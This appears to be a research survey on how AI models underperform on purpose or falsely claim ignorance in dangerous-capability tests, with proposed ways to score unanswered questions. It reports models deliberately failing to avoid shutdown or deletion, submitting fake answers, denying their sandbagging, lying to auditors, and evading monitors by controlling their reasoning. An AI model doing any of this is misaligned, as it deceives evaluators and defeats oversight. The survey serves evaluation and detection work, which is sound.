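Models may also hold back because of who seems to be asking. In 2026 experiments, researchers rewrote each of 494 requests for medical advice from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, in two ways. Both versions asked the same medical question, but one implied that the user was a bad person. In one example, a user's husband suddenly starts slurring his words while the user is sorting receipts. In one version the receipts are for a charity drive, and in the other the user is sorting them to cover up the theft of donations.

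Models scored lower when the user seemed malicious, because their answers were shorter and made fewer points. Where the two answers contradicted each other, neither was consistently more accurate. The effects were small and not always consistent. In the researchers' simplified illustration, a user who plans to rob a bank hears about four antidepressants, and a user with an exam coming up hears about six. This is the "thinner answer" from the virus-culture example rather than a claim of ignorance, because the models never said they had nothing more to offer.

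The researchers tried to rule out ordinary refusals. If either version of a request led a model to refuse, to announce that it would give only a partial answer, or to dwell on ethics, they dropped both versions for that model. Dropping every response that mentioned ethics at all made little difference. To their surprise, open-weight models modified not to refuse gave similar results.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked models to review scientific literature from memory. Models tended to cite fewer papers and make fewer factual claims for the malicious user, though again not consistently. They were no more likely to invent papers for that user. When the researchers asked for code that trains a small statistical model, they found no difference in quality, but they ran few trials.

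The closest of these tests to a dangerous-capability evaluation used multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers reworded the questions to imply that the user was a terrorist or criminal, and accuracy mostly stayed the same. Two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models gave answers in the wrong format more often, but their correctly formatted answers were just as accurate. But the researchers repeated each question until the model complied, and dropped the question if it never did, so they would probably have discarded any "I don't know" answers. The result is evidence that these models don't choose wrong answers for malicious users, but it can't show whether they claim ignorance.

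The researchers doubt whether the shorter answers amount to sandbagging. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, and many of its criteria give credit for points that don't directly address the question. The models may also have been partly refusing without saying so, or some other difference between the two versions may have affected the answers. For example, the literature experiment at first compared a user writing a racist tweet with one writing a professional report, and a model could reasonably assume that a tweet needs less detail.

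### What sets off the denial

Training is the most likely cause of the false denials. Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain subjects, and the models withhold what they know about those same subjects. Claude's denials may also be a by-product of its refusal training. The success of the example answers also suggests that training is the cause, because a model hiding its knowledge for a purpose would have no obvious reason to stop after 16 unrelated questions.

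None of these cases shows a model reasoning about what would happen if it scored well. The models had little reason to do so, because the prompts didn't mention safeguards, retraining or any other consequence of a high score. The cases show that a model can falsely deny an ability without a strategy, but they can't show how it would behave if a high score had bad consequences for it.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a constructed test that comes closer to strategic denial. A model plays a stock trader who trades on a secret tip about a merger and must then say whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. Answering "no" is a false claim of ignorance, because the tip is in the prompt. The researchers varied whether the manager reading the report already knew about the tip, while keeping the financial payoff neutral. They measured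 the models' preference for the concealing answer separately from what the models wrote. That preference was 33 percentage points stronger in Google's Gemma, and 13 points stronger in Qwen, when the manager didn't know about the tip.

Here the subject stayed the same and only the chance of misleading someone changed, so a habit of avoiding certain subjects wouldn't explain the effect. But the size of the effect also depended on how the researchers framed the scenario, and a follow-up on the exact wording was inconclusive. Also, the models were denying that they had received a message, not that they had a skill or expert knowledge. To find out whether a model would deny a skill or knowledge to avoid the consequences of a high score, experimenters have to tell it what those consequences are.

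## Experiments on deliberate underperformance in dangerous-capability tests

Language models will score low on purpose when a prompt tells them to, and some have done so after merely reading that a high score would lead to restrictions on them. But in nearly all of these experiments, the researchers asked for wrong answers, counted only wrong answers or gave the model no way to decline. The results show that models can hide what they know, but not whether they would do so by claiming ignorance.

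### Prompts that ask for wrong answers

In a study first published in 2024, van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge while answering general questions properly. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the models were told "You must give a wrong answer" whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. They did so, though they readily gave the right answers under control instructions. They had nothing to gain from a low score, and answering "I don't know" would have broken the instruction.

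The study also got models to aim for a chosen score, which could let a strong model pass for a weaker one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar example in which a model told to reach a low accuracy answered a simple general question incorrectly.

Other experiments gave the model a reason to fail, but still told it how. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) used questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The prompt warned the model that if it showed advanced knowledge, its developers would not deploy it and would delete its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It then suggested giving incorrect answers and named a wrong option. The model could have written "I don't know" in its explanation, but the prompt steered it toward a wrong answer instead. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness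 of Language Models* (2025), the prompt threatened the model with shutdown and told it to get as many answers wrong as possible. It also limited each reply to three characters, a letter between parentheses, so the model couldn't claim ignorance.

A model has more ways to fail a task that involves software tools. Bloom and Cooney, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describe an experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B attempted 78 hacking puzzles, each solved by finding a hidden string called a flag. A prompt that described the model as a terrible assistant whose goal was to hide its abilities cut its success rate from 46% to 26%. Sometimes it submitted the words "Fake flag". More often it did part of the task, wrote an arbitrary string to a file, then read the file back and submitted the string as if it had found it. The model could also report that it couldn't find the flag. The experimenters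 labelled a run as sandbagging if the model failed a puzzle it had solved without the prompt, so their labels don't separate any such reports from false flags.

### Warnings about a high score

In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through research in mathematics. It also let the model know that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right, so a low score served the model's goal. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the model did worse than without the warning and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. The evidence is about lower scores rather than claims of ignorance, although answering "I don't know" would have kept the score under 50% just as well.

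In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 failed questions on purpose and later denied it. The denial is closer to a false claim of ignorance than the wrong answers are, because the model made a false statement about itself. It also means that evaluators can't determine whether a model did its best just by asking it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 also sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Across 24 test environments covering many kinds of deception, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.5% of runs and o3 in 5.1%. A helpful-only version of GPT-5 did so in 28%, which suggests that a model without a habit of refusing may be more likely to deceive evaluators in other ways.

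*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) examines how much the wording of the warning matters. Each model opened two files, one with questions and one with documentation about the test. A simple handwritten warning in the documentation that a score above 50% would trigger "unlearning" (removal of the ability) had almost no effect. GPT-4o-mini got 97.8% of arithmetic questions right, the same as when the warning was that a low score would trigger unlearning.

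Chaudhary then had another language model rewrite the documentation repeatedly to lower scores. These versions included urgent warnings, made-up jargon and testimonials from models that had supposedly lost their abilities.

| Model | Arithmetic, low score punished | Arithmetic, simple warning | Arithmetic, rewritten warning | Science and maths exam, rewritten warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% | 68.2% (from 81.8%) |
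| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% | 33.3% (from 73.5%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% | 57.3% (from 80.3%) |

These models underperformed conspicuously. GPT-4o-mini scored 4% on 600 multiple-choice questions, while guessing would score about 10% even with ten options per question, so comparing its score with chance would reveal the underperformance. It could have answered a third of the questions correctly and still stayed well under 50%. The size of the drop looks more like a reaction to alarming text than a calculated attempt to stay below that level.

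They were also bad at carrying out their plans on harder questions. On up to 78% of the science and maths exam questions it could answer, GPT-4o-mini showed an intention to fail in its reasoning but then submitted the right answer. In one run it reasoned that it would protect itself by choosing B, $25,300, and then submitted A, the correct $23,000. An "I don't know" option might have made hiding easier for this model, since it wouldn't have had to choose a wrong answer. But three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and Chaudhary counted a question as sandbagged when the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

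### A harmless task with a dangerous label

The October 2026 test in *Propensities Please* shows that results depend heavily on whether the model believes the warning. The experimenters gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, ordinary data-analysis questions to solve by writing and running code. Each question came with the warning note described earlier, which presented it as item 15 of 20 in a fictional "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery" and put the model's score exactly at the ceiling of ten correct answers.

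The model's system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation, gave it the goal of helping as many users as possible, which it couldn't do after being modified. The prompt also instructed it to perform at a level that wouldn't get it judged dangerous and not to reveal that it was doing so, but didn't specify how.

Kimi never failed on purpose without the note, but did so on 43% of questions with it. In about half of the runs with the note, Kimi's reasoning showed doubt that the task was really a dangerous-capability evaluation, and it then failed on purpose only about 6% of the time. When it accepted the note, it failed on purpose about 95% of the time.

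The experimenters next fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that described the test battery as real and its consequences as serious. Kimi then sandbagged on 96% of questions, and its doubts almost disappeared. Across six variations in the wording and setting of the note, the sandbagging rate rose from 47% to 86%, but it stayed at zero when there was no note. A model may therefore perform honestly in an artificial test only because it doesn't believe in the penalty.

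Kimi wrote its own answers, so it could have claimed ignorance, but the scoring would not have clearly identified such claims. A question counted as sandbagged only if the answer was wrong and another model, reading the whole transcript, judged that Kimi had answered wrongly on purpose. A written "I don't know" might have been counted as a deliberate wrong answer, as an honest failure, or not at all.

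### Are the models just obeying?

*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. It objects that the models' behaviour in van der Weij and colleagues' study fits a much more ordinary explanation, which is that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible". Comparing a prompt that asks for wrong answers with one that asks for right answers can't rule this out.

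The critique also suggests checking such claims by repeating an experiment with a harmless cover story. For sandbagging, an experimenter could tell a model to answer cooking questions wrongly. If it complied just as often, the original result would reflect obedience and have nothing to do with dangerous knowledge.

The objection is strongest against the experiments that asked for wrong answers. It is weaker against Apollo Research's, where the model had to connect a low score with its goal, although the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat. Apollo also tested GPT-5 in a scenario where honest measurements could get an organisation shut down. GPT-5 gave an auditor false figures in 3% of runs with an ordinary goal, and in 21% when the prompt stressed that nothing else mattered. The stronger wording accounted for most of the deception, but some occurred without it.

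Van der Weij and colleagues' definition of sandbagging includes low scores that the developer wants, so a model that underperforms on instruction counts. That doesn't help answer whether a model would sandbag for its own reasons. *Propensities Please*, a later paper that shares a co-author, Felix Hofstätter, with their study, accepts that a prompted model "is not acting on its own propensity". The researchers had first looked for models that would behave well only because they suspected oversight. They tested 13 open-weight models in scenarios with threats such as decommissioning, and none did so reliably.

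Chaudhary concludes from a more direct test that the models weren't merely following instructions. The test used 2,419 questions that a model answered correctly in a normal run but incorrectly under the rewritten warning. Chaudhary replaced the model's reasoning under the warning with its reasoning from the normal run. In 99.3% of cases, the replaced reasoning had shown signs of sandbagging and the swap restored the right answer.

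Swapping in reasoning that works through to the right answer should restore that answer whether the model had been obeying the document or trying to protect itself. The swap is therefore good evidence that the written reasoning led to the wrong answers, but not evidence of the model's motive. The rewritten documents were also designed to convince the model that it had to underperform, which is close to telling it to.

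### A search of real test runs

If models sandbagged without being prompted to, the records of ordinary evaluations might contain signs of it. Bloom and Cooney report that AISI searched 2,700 such records from tests of AI agents between January and March 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 read each record and rated how likely it was to contain sandbagging, awareness of being tested or a refusal. It flagged 12 records for possible sandbagging, but human reviewers judged them all to be false alarms. The reviewers confirmed two cases of awareness of being tested and three refusals.

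This evidence has an advantage over the experiments because the models were doing real tasks and their responses were unrestricted. But the search would have missed a careful sandbagger. To check the monitor, the team had models produce about 100 transcripts of the behaviours it was looking for, and the monitor caught 84% of the sandbagging. The prompt for those transcripts told the models to be explicit about the flaws they added and to leave notes about their strategy, so the 84% applies to models that write down what they are doing. On the hacking puzzles, where the prompt asked for no such notes, a model reading the transcripts separated deliberate failures from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.74.

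One of the prompts used to check the monitor told a model to refuse every task and make up a plausible argument for why it couldn't do it, which is close to false ignorance. The team classed this behaviour as refusal rather than sandbagging, and the 84% doesn't cover it. Anyone repeating the search should therefore check the refusals, as well as the sandbagging flags, for false claims of inability.

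AISI thought that early 2025 models probably couldn't sandbag without mentioning it in their reasoning. That assumption was probably fair then, but it is much less reliable for newer models.

### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform undetected, can evade even monitors built specifically to catch sandbagging. According to the card, a monitor that sees only the model's actions is of little use because a deliberate failure can look the same as an honest one. Monitors therefore have to rely on the chain of thought, which Astra controls much better than its predecessors do.

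OpenAI measured this control by giving models a problem along with an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed the instruction 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the correct answer. A model that can find an answer without writing about it could presumably also withhold one without writing about it, at least on questions that need only recall. This may be harder on longer problems, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

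Astra also often writes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version for deception and sabotage, found such remarks in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, it found them in 51%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour but didn't treat that as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this awareness and only three days of testing. When OpenAI had Astra continue real coding tasks from OpenAI staff, it showed signs of suspecting a test in about 10% of cases.

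Awareness of being tested doesn't affect sandbagging in a simple way. A model has to recognise a dangerous-capability evaluation before it can strategically underperform on it, but Kimi answered honestly when it suspected the evaluation was fake. For GPT-5, Apollo Research found no consistent relationship between awareness and deception within individual test environments.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. Even so, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations have made the company less certain. The evidence on Google's models is less direct. According to a reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the study found more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3.1 than in versions 3.0 and 2.5. The reader asks whether the newer model is less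 aligned, better at spotting opportunities or more willing to play along with a fictional scenario. The last possibility is another instance of the obedience problem.

### Threatened models that had to answer

In one large experiment, models under threat seemed to give wrong answers rather than admit ignorance. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) gave 11 models 291 tasks that tested whether they could recognise an unanswerable question, ask about an ambiguous one or find mistakes in a draft solution. Some prompts included a threat, such as shutdown or replacement, and an instruction to answer every question. Under these conditions, the accuracy of eight models fell by 12 to 30 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro normally declined every unanswerable question, but with these prompts it declined only 16% of them and usually picked an option instead.

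The drop in accuracy came mainly from the added instruction, not the threat. For unanswerable questions, the instruction told models not to refuse or "claim insufficient information". When Kumar kept the threat but removed the instruction, accuracy recovered, and the threat alone changed it by less than three points in any model. When Kumar kept the instruction but replaced the threat with a harmless message, the same eight models got worse. They gave wrong answers because the prompt had forbidden the correct and honest response, which was to admit ignorance. The experiment is therefore about false claims of knowledge, not false claims of ignorance.

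The result is still useful to an evaluator who plans to insist on an answer. Most of the models complied when told to answer, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. The two Claude models mostly kept declining unanswerable questions. That was the right response to those questions, but it suggests that a simple instruction may not make every model choose an option.

### The missing experiment

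No published experiment appears to give a model a reason to hide its knowledge and then let it choose freely between a wrong answer and a claim of ignorance.

| Experiment | What the model could gain by scoring low | Was "I don't know" available? |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Weij and colleagues | Nothing beyond following the prompt | No, the prompt required a wrong answer |
| *Monitorability as a Free Gift* | Avoiding deletion | Yes, but the prompt suggested wrong answers |
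| *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* | Avoiding shutdown | No, only an option letter |
| Chaudhary | Keeping its abilities | Not as a listed option; mostly multiple-choice |
| *Propensities Please* | Keeping its abilities and serving its goal | Yes, but the scoring looked for wrong answers |

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) has the closest design, although it studied a different question. It compared models trained to see themselves as incapable with versions trained to see themselves as capable. When the researchers added "I don't know" to the answer options, the "incapable" versions favoured it more, by about 7 to 16 points depending on the model and training run. They also did so on questions that both versions had answered correctly without the option. These were false claims of ignorance, but the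 models had no strategic reason to make them.

To fill the gap, an experimenter could combine that answer format with the incentives from the sandbagging studies. The experimenter would first collect harmless four-option questions that the model knows, keeping only those it answers correctly five times in a row with the options reshuffled each time. Random guessing would have a one in 1,024 chance of passing this test. The experimenter would then add "I don't know" as a fifth option and tell the model that choosing it lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does.

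Each question would appear with no note about consequences, with a note that a low score would lead to restrictions, and with a note that a high score would. The second note matters because any talk of restrictions might make a model more cautious, and caution alone could produce more "I don't know" answers. Results on 400 known questions might look like this invented example:

| Note | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
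|---|---|---|---|
| None | 388 | 8 | 4 |
| Low score leads to restrictions | 380 | 8 | 12 |
| High score leads to restrictions | 240 | 20 | 140 |

Here, caution might explain the increase from 4 to 12, but not the increase to 140, because the stakes are just as high in the second row. The model would be hiding its knowledge, mainly by claiming ignorance. If the 140 were in the "Wrong" column instead, the existing research on wrong answers would be a better guide to how models hide what they know.

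The prompt shouldn't tell the model to underperform or suggest how. Without those instructions, many models would probably answer honestly, so a second version could tell the model to stay below a certain score by any method. That version couldn't show whether a model would hide its knowledge without being told to, but it could show which method the model tends to use. Models that researchers have trained to sandbag, like those Taylor and colleagues built for a blind auditing game, would be less suitable if their training had already determined how they underperform.

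A final variation would change which response risks getting the model caught. The experimenter could tell the model either that staff review every unanswered question or that they review only wrong answers. If the model gave wrong answers in the first case and left questions unanswered in the second, neither caution nor a habit of avoiding the subject would explain the switch.

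## Recording and scoring unanswered questions

An evaluator can't judge claims of ignorance that the test software has already counted as mistakes, so the first step is to read and sort the responses before calculating any score.

Suppose a model takes a 200-question test on dangerous pathogens, and the developer has decided that a score of 60% would call for stronger safeguards. The model gets 88 questions right, or 44%, which looks safely below the threshold. The full record might look like this:

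| Response | Number | What belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | Any reply that commits to the right answer, even a hesitant one |
| Wrong | 22 | Any reply that commits to a wrong answer |
| Refused | 12 | "I won't help with this" |
| Claimed ignorance | 70 | "I don't know" or "I can't work this out" |
| Unreadable | 8 | Empty, cut off, or in a format the software can't read |

The model answered only 110 of the 200 questions, which the figure of 44% doesn't reveal.

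Some responses are hard to classify. Under the grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual recall, a reply that names Barack Obama's daughters but then expresses uncertainty is correct. Dangerous-capability tests should use the same rule, because a right answer shows knowledge however confident the model claims to be. An ambiguous "I can't help with that" could be a refusal or a claim of ignorance, so it is best to mark it as doubtful.

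A reply may be unreadable because of a fault in the test software. For Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models, the software asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: $LETTERS". Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection AI hadn't set it to ignore the sign.

### Coverage and the range of possible scores

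Coverage is the share of questions that the model answered. Together with the number of right answers, it sets limits on the true score, meaning the score the model would get if it answered every question as well as it could. For a test with *N* questions:

- **Coverage** is answered / *N*, here 110 / 200 = 55%.
- **Accuracy on answered questions** is correct / answered, here 88 / 110 = 80%.
- **The lowest possible score** is correct / *N*, here 88 / 200 = 44%.
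- **The highest possible score** is (correct + unanswered) / *N*, here (88 + 90) / 200 = 89%.

To reach the 60% threshold, the model would need 120 right answers, 32 more than it gave. It would have to get about 36% of the 90 unanswered questions right, and it got 80% right on the ones it answered. If the questions have four options, even blind guessing on those 90 would bring its score to about 55%. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the model is above the threshold. With 88 right answers, the test could rule that out only if the model had left at most 31 questions unanswered.

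The 80% figure isn't a good estimate of the true score either. An honest model mostly declines the questions that are hardest for it, so its accuracy on the rest is higher than it would be on the full test. A model that is hiding its knowledge may decline the questions it could answer best, which could make the figure too low.

If the model also gave some of its 22 wrong answers on purpose, its true score could be above the range's upper limit of 89%. The range also isn't adjusted for lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that guesses gets about one question right for every three it gets wrong, so 22 wrong answers suggest that about seven of the 88 right ones were lucky. Adding more questions doesn't narrow the range, as it would a margin of error, if the model declines the same share of them.

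Published results show how much coverage matters. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that they designed to be hard for models. Two of the models they tested had similarly low scores:

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Range of possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 8.6% to 9.5% |
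| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 5.7% to 80.7% |

GPT-4o-mini tried to answer almost every question and plainly didn't know the answers. An evaluator can't tell much about what Claude 3 Sonnet knew from its score alone. Its true score was probably near the bottom of the range, because it got only 23% right on the questions it did try and had no obvious reason to hide knowledge of trivia. On a test of pathogen knowledge, an evaluator can't assume that the model has no reason to hide what it knows.

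### How existing tests treat non-answers

Some tests make a claim of ignorance impossible, and others record it as a mistake.

| Test | What happens to "I don't know" | Can a reader work out the range? |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | The model can't give this answer | There is no range, because coverage is always 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Counts as wrong | No |
| World Class Biology | Counts as wrong, though refusals have their own count | No |
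| LAB-Bench | The model can choose an "insufficient information" option | Yes |
| SimpleQA | Counts as "not attempted", along with refusals | Yes |

The entries for the Virology Capabilities Test and World Class Biology describe how Reflection AI scored them.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) records an answer to every question, even when the model would have written "I don't know". A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D scores highest. This removes claims of ignorance from the results, but the model has no chance to reason before it answers, so it may get fewer questions right than it could. Li, Pan and colleagues say that models that do poorly on the test probably lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but they later acknowledge that a model might keep hazardous knowledge and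 refuse to share it.

Each question on the Virology Capabilities Test lists four to ten statements, and the model has to select every true statement and no false ones. Reflection AI used the 107 questions that need no images and marked a reply incorrect unless it exactly matched the key. Beam scored 52%. A reader can't tell how many of the other replies were mistakes and how many were refusals or claims of ignorance.

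Reflection AI did count refusals on World Class Biology, which has open-ended questions. Beam got 37.9% right and refused 4.9%, so it was right on 39.8% of the questions it didn't refuse. Counting every refusal as a right answer gives 42.8%, but Beam's highest possible score could be above that. The model that sorted the replies counted a reply as a refusal only if Beam said it was unwilling to answer, so it counted any "I don't know" as wrong.

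LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of practical biology research, came closest to what an evaluator needs. Each multiple-choice question had an extra option for insufficient information, and the results included overall accuracy, the share of questions answered (coverage) and accuracy on those questions. However, the option is ambiguous, because a model could choose it either when it doesn't know the answer or when it thinks the question leaves something out. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor, mostly uses open answers, so a scorer would have to recognise a claim of ignorance from the text.

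SimpleQA separates non-answers from mistakes but doesn't distinguish between types of non-answer. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades and puts replies in which the model says it doesn't know, refuses or is too vague into a single grade. Small differences in the rules also change which grade a reply gets. Wei and colleagues mark a reply as incorrect if it names both the right footballer and a wrong one. *SimpleQA Verified* counts a hedged reply as not attempted if it names several candidates without settling on one. An evaluator who compares coverage across two tests should check that both use the same rule.

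Tasks with software tools raise the same problem. Reflection AI had Beam make 30 attempts at designing DNA fragments. Beam succeeded in 23, refused one, failed four and ran out of time in two. The company left out the two unfinished attempts and reported 23 out of 28, or 82%. Across all 30 attempts, the success rate is 77% if the refused and unfinished attempts count as failures and 87% if they count as successes.

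### What developers do about refusals

Refusals can greatly change a score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two results from Vals AI, an independent testing company, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 93% when another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable's filters had blocked. When Vals AI counted the blocked questions as failures, the score was 56%, and Fable's rank fell from second to 94th. Neither score measures what Fable knows, because the first includes another model's answers and the second includes questions that never reached Fable.

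An evaluator therefore has to record which system produced each non-answer, and sometimes which produced each answer. Anthropic's coding tool noted only in a separate log that Opus had taken over. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) handles this well by counting the model's own refusals separately from requests that the provider blocked. It excludes both from its pass rates, so a reader needs the refusal counts to interpret those rates.

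Developers also train models to avoid refusing outright. OpenAI measures GPT-6 Astra by its rate of "safe completions", responses that break none of the company's rules. A safe completion can be less detailed, so it may fail an open-ended question without looking like a refusal. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's warning that such training can make test scores underestimate a model's abilities. It also suggests that a few of Astra's large gains on biology tests came from the way OpenAI adjusted for refusals.

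A more direct solution is to test a helpful-only version of the model, which has not learned to refuse. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. Anthropic had also tested a helpful-only version, so it could still conclude that Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run a campaign by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, which a test of a model that refused would have missed.

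A helpful-only version of a model can still falsely claim ignorance. "I don't know" can come from training that teaches models to admit uncertainty, and developers have no reason to remove that training. If a model hides its knowledge to avoid restrictions, making it willing to help with harmful requests doesn't remove that reason. In Apollo Research's tests, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 was more deceptive than the ordinary version. The developer may also miss the problem, because a judge that looks only for unwillingness will report a refusal rate of zero.

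The separate counts show whether the problem remains. Suppose the developer gives the 200 pathogen questions to a helpful-only version:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Claimed ignorance | Unreadable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 22 | 12 | 70 | 8 | 44% to 89% |
| Helpful-only | 97 | 25 | 0 | 72 | 6 | 48.5% to 87.5% |

The refusals have disappeared, but the range is almost as wide as before, and the threshold of 60% is still well inside it.

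### When to give credit for "I don't know"

Outside dangerous-capability tests, researchers often want models to admit ignorance more. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make things up partly because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

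Their remedy is to state a confidence level, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

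This discourages made-up answers but measures danger poorly. Under the 75% rule, the model in the pathogen example would earn 88 − (3 × 22) = 22 points out of 200. A developer can't compare that figure with a threshold based on right answers. The rule also requires the model to withhold an answer it is only 50% sure of, even though someone with malicious intent might find that answer useful.

In the same scheme, the setting *t* = 0 suits dangerous-capability tests. A wrong answer carries no penalty, and Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to "make your best guess even if you are unsure". An honest model following this instruction should answer nearly everything. Running the test at several values of *t* would be more informative. If a model answers more laboratory questions as *t* falls but declines the same pathogen questions at every value, low confidence isn't a good explanation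 for its non-answers.

Evaluators can safely give credit for declining a question when nobody could know the answer, because the model isn't withholding anything. Most of the relevant questions in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) are of this kind, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers found that training models to reason reduced the rate at which they declined such questions by 24% on average, and that when models did decline, it was usually appropriate. Widespread non-answers to answerable pathogen questions would therefore be unusual for the models they tested.

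AbstentionBench wouldn't help identify false claims of ignorance, however. Its definition of declining includes "I don't know", "I can't answer" and partial answers. The model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time. On a 200-question test, a 12% error rate would put about 24 responses in the wrong category, enough to shift the range by several points. Evaluators should have people check a sample of the labels, especially when a score is near a threshold.

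Training a model to admit ignorance can also teach it to claim ignorance falsely. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat a set of trivia questions, ten times each. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right, and trained the model to say it didn't know the answer to any other question. So the model was taught to claim ignorance even on questions it had answered correctly nine times out of ten. The trained model also declined some questions that it had answered correctly every time. It did so less often when the training method explicitly ranked the right answer above "I don't know" on known questions.

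Rewarding "I don't know" only after checking what the model knows is safer than rewarding it everywhere. *BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to testing. It treats concealing an ability as dishonest and measures the share of known questions that a model answers correctly. But it counts a question as known only if the model gets it right when asked several times. The check therefore catches a model that conceals an answer inconsistently, but a model that says "I don't know" every time would appear not to know the answer, and the benchmark would count its replies as honest.

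### Comparing dangerous questions with harmless ones

To judge whether 70 claims of ignorance is a lot, evaluators need to know how often the same model claims ignorance elsewhere. The best comparison is a harmless test with the same format and difficulty. SecureBio's tests of laboratory methods and of human pathogens are a reasonable pair. Reflection AI reports that a score of 33% on the laboratory test or 31% on the pathogen test beats the median expert. The 13 models it compared scored between 43% and 59% on laboratory methods and between 48% and 61% on pathogens, so the pathogen questions are, if anything, slightly easier for models. The Virology Capabilities Test would be a worse match for the laboratory test, because experts scored only 21% on its text questions.

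Suppose the model in the example claims ignorance on 20 of 200 harmless questions (10%) and 70 of 200 dangerous ones (35%). The standard error of the 25-point gap is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or about 4 points. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater if several questions share one scenario, as in World Class Biology, where 96 questions belong to 46 sets.

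A finer comparison groups the questions by how many other models answer them correctly:

| Other models that answer correctly | "I don't know" on harmless questions | "I don't know" on dangerous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 2 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| About half | 6 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Few | 12 of 60 | 24 of 60 |

On the harmless questions, this invented model claims ignorance more often when the question is harder, as an honest model should. On the dangerous ones, it claims ignorance almost as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so its claims seem to depend more on the subject than on the difficulty.

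That still doesn't show that the claims are false, because the developer may have removed the knowledge. When Li, Pan and colleagues used an unlearning method on a small model, Zephyr-7B, its score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A model like this would have a large gap between dangerous and harmless questions without hiding anything. The method also damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology, so it helps to include some harmless virology questions in the comparison. If the model claims ignorance of those as well, careless removal becomes more likely, though a model that avoids the whole subject would produce the same result.

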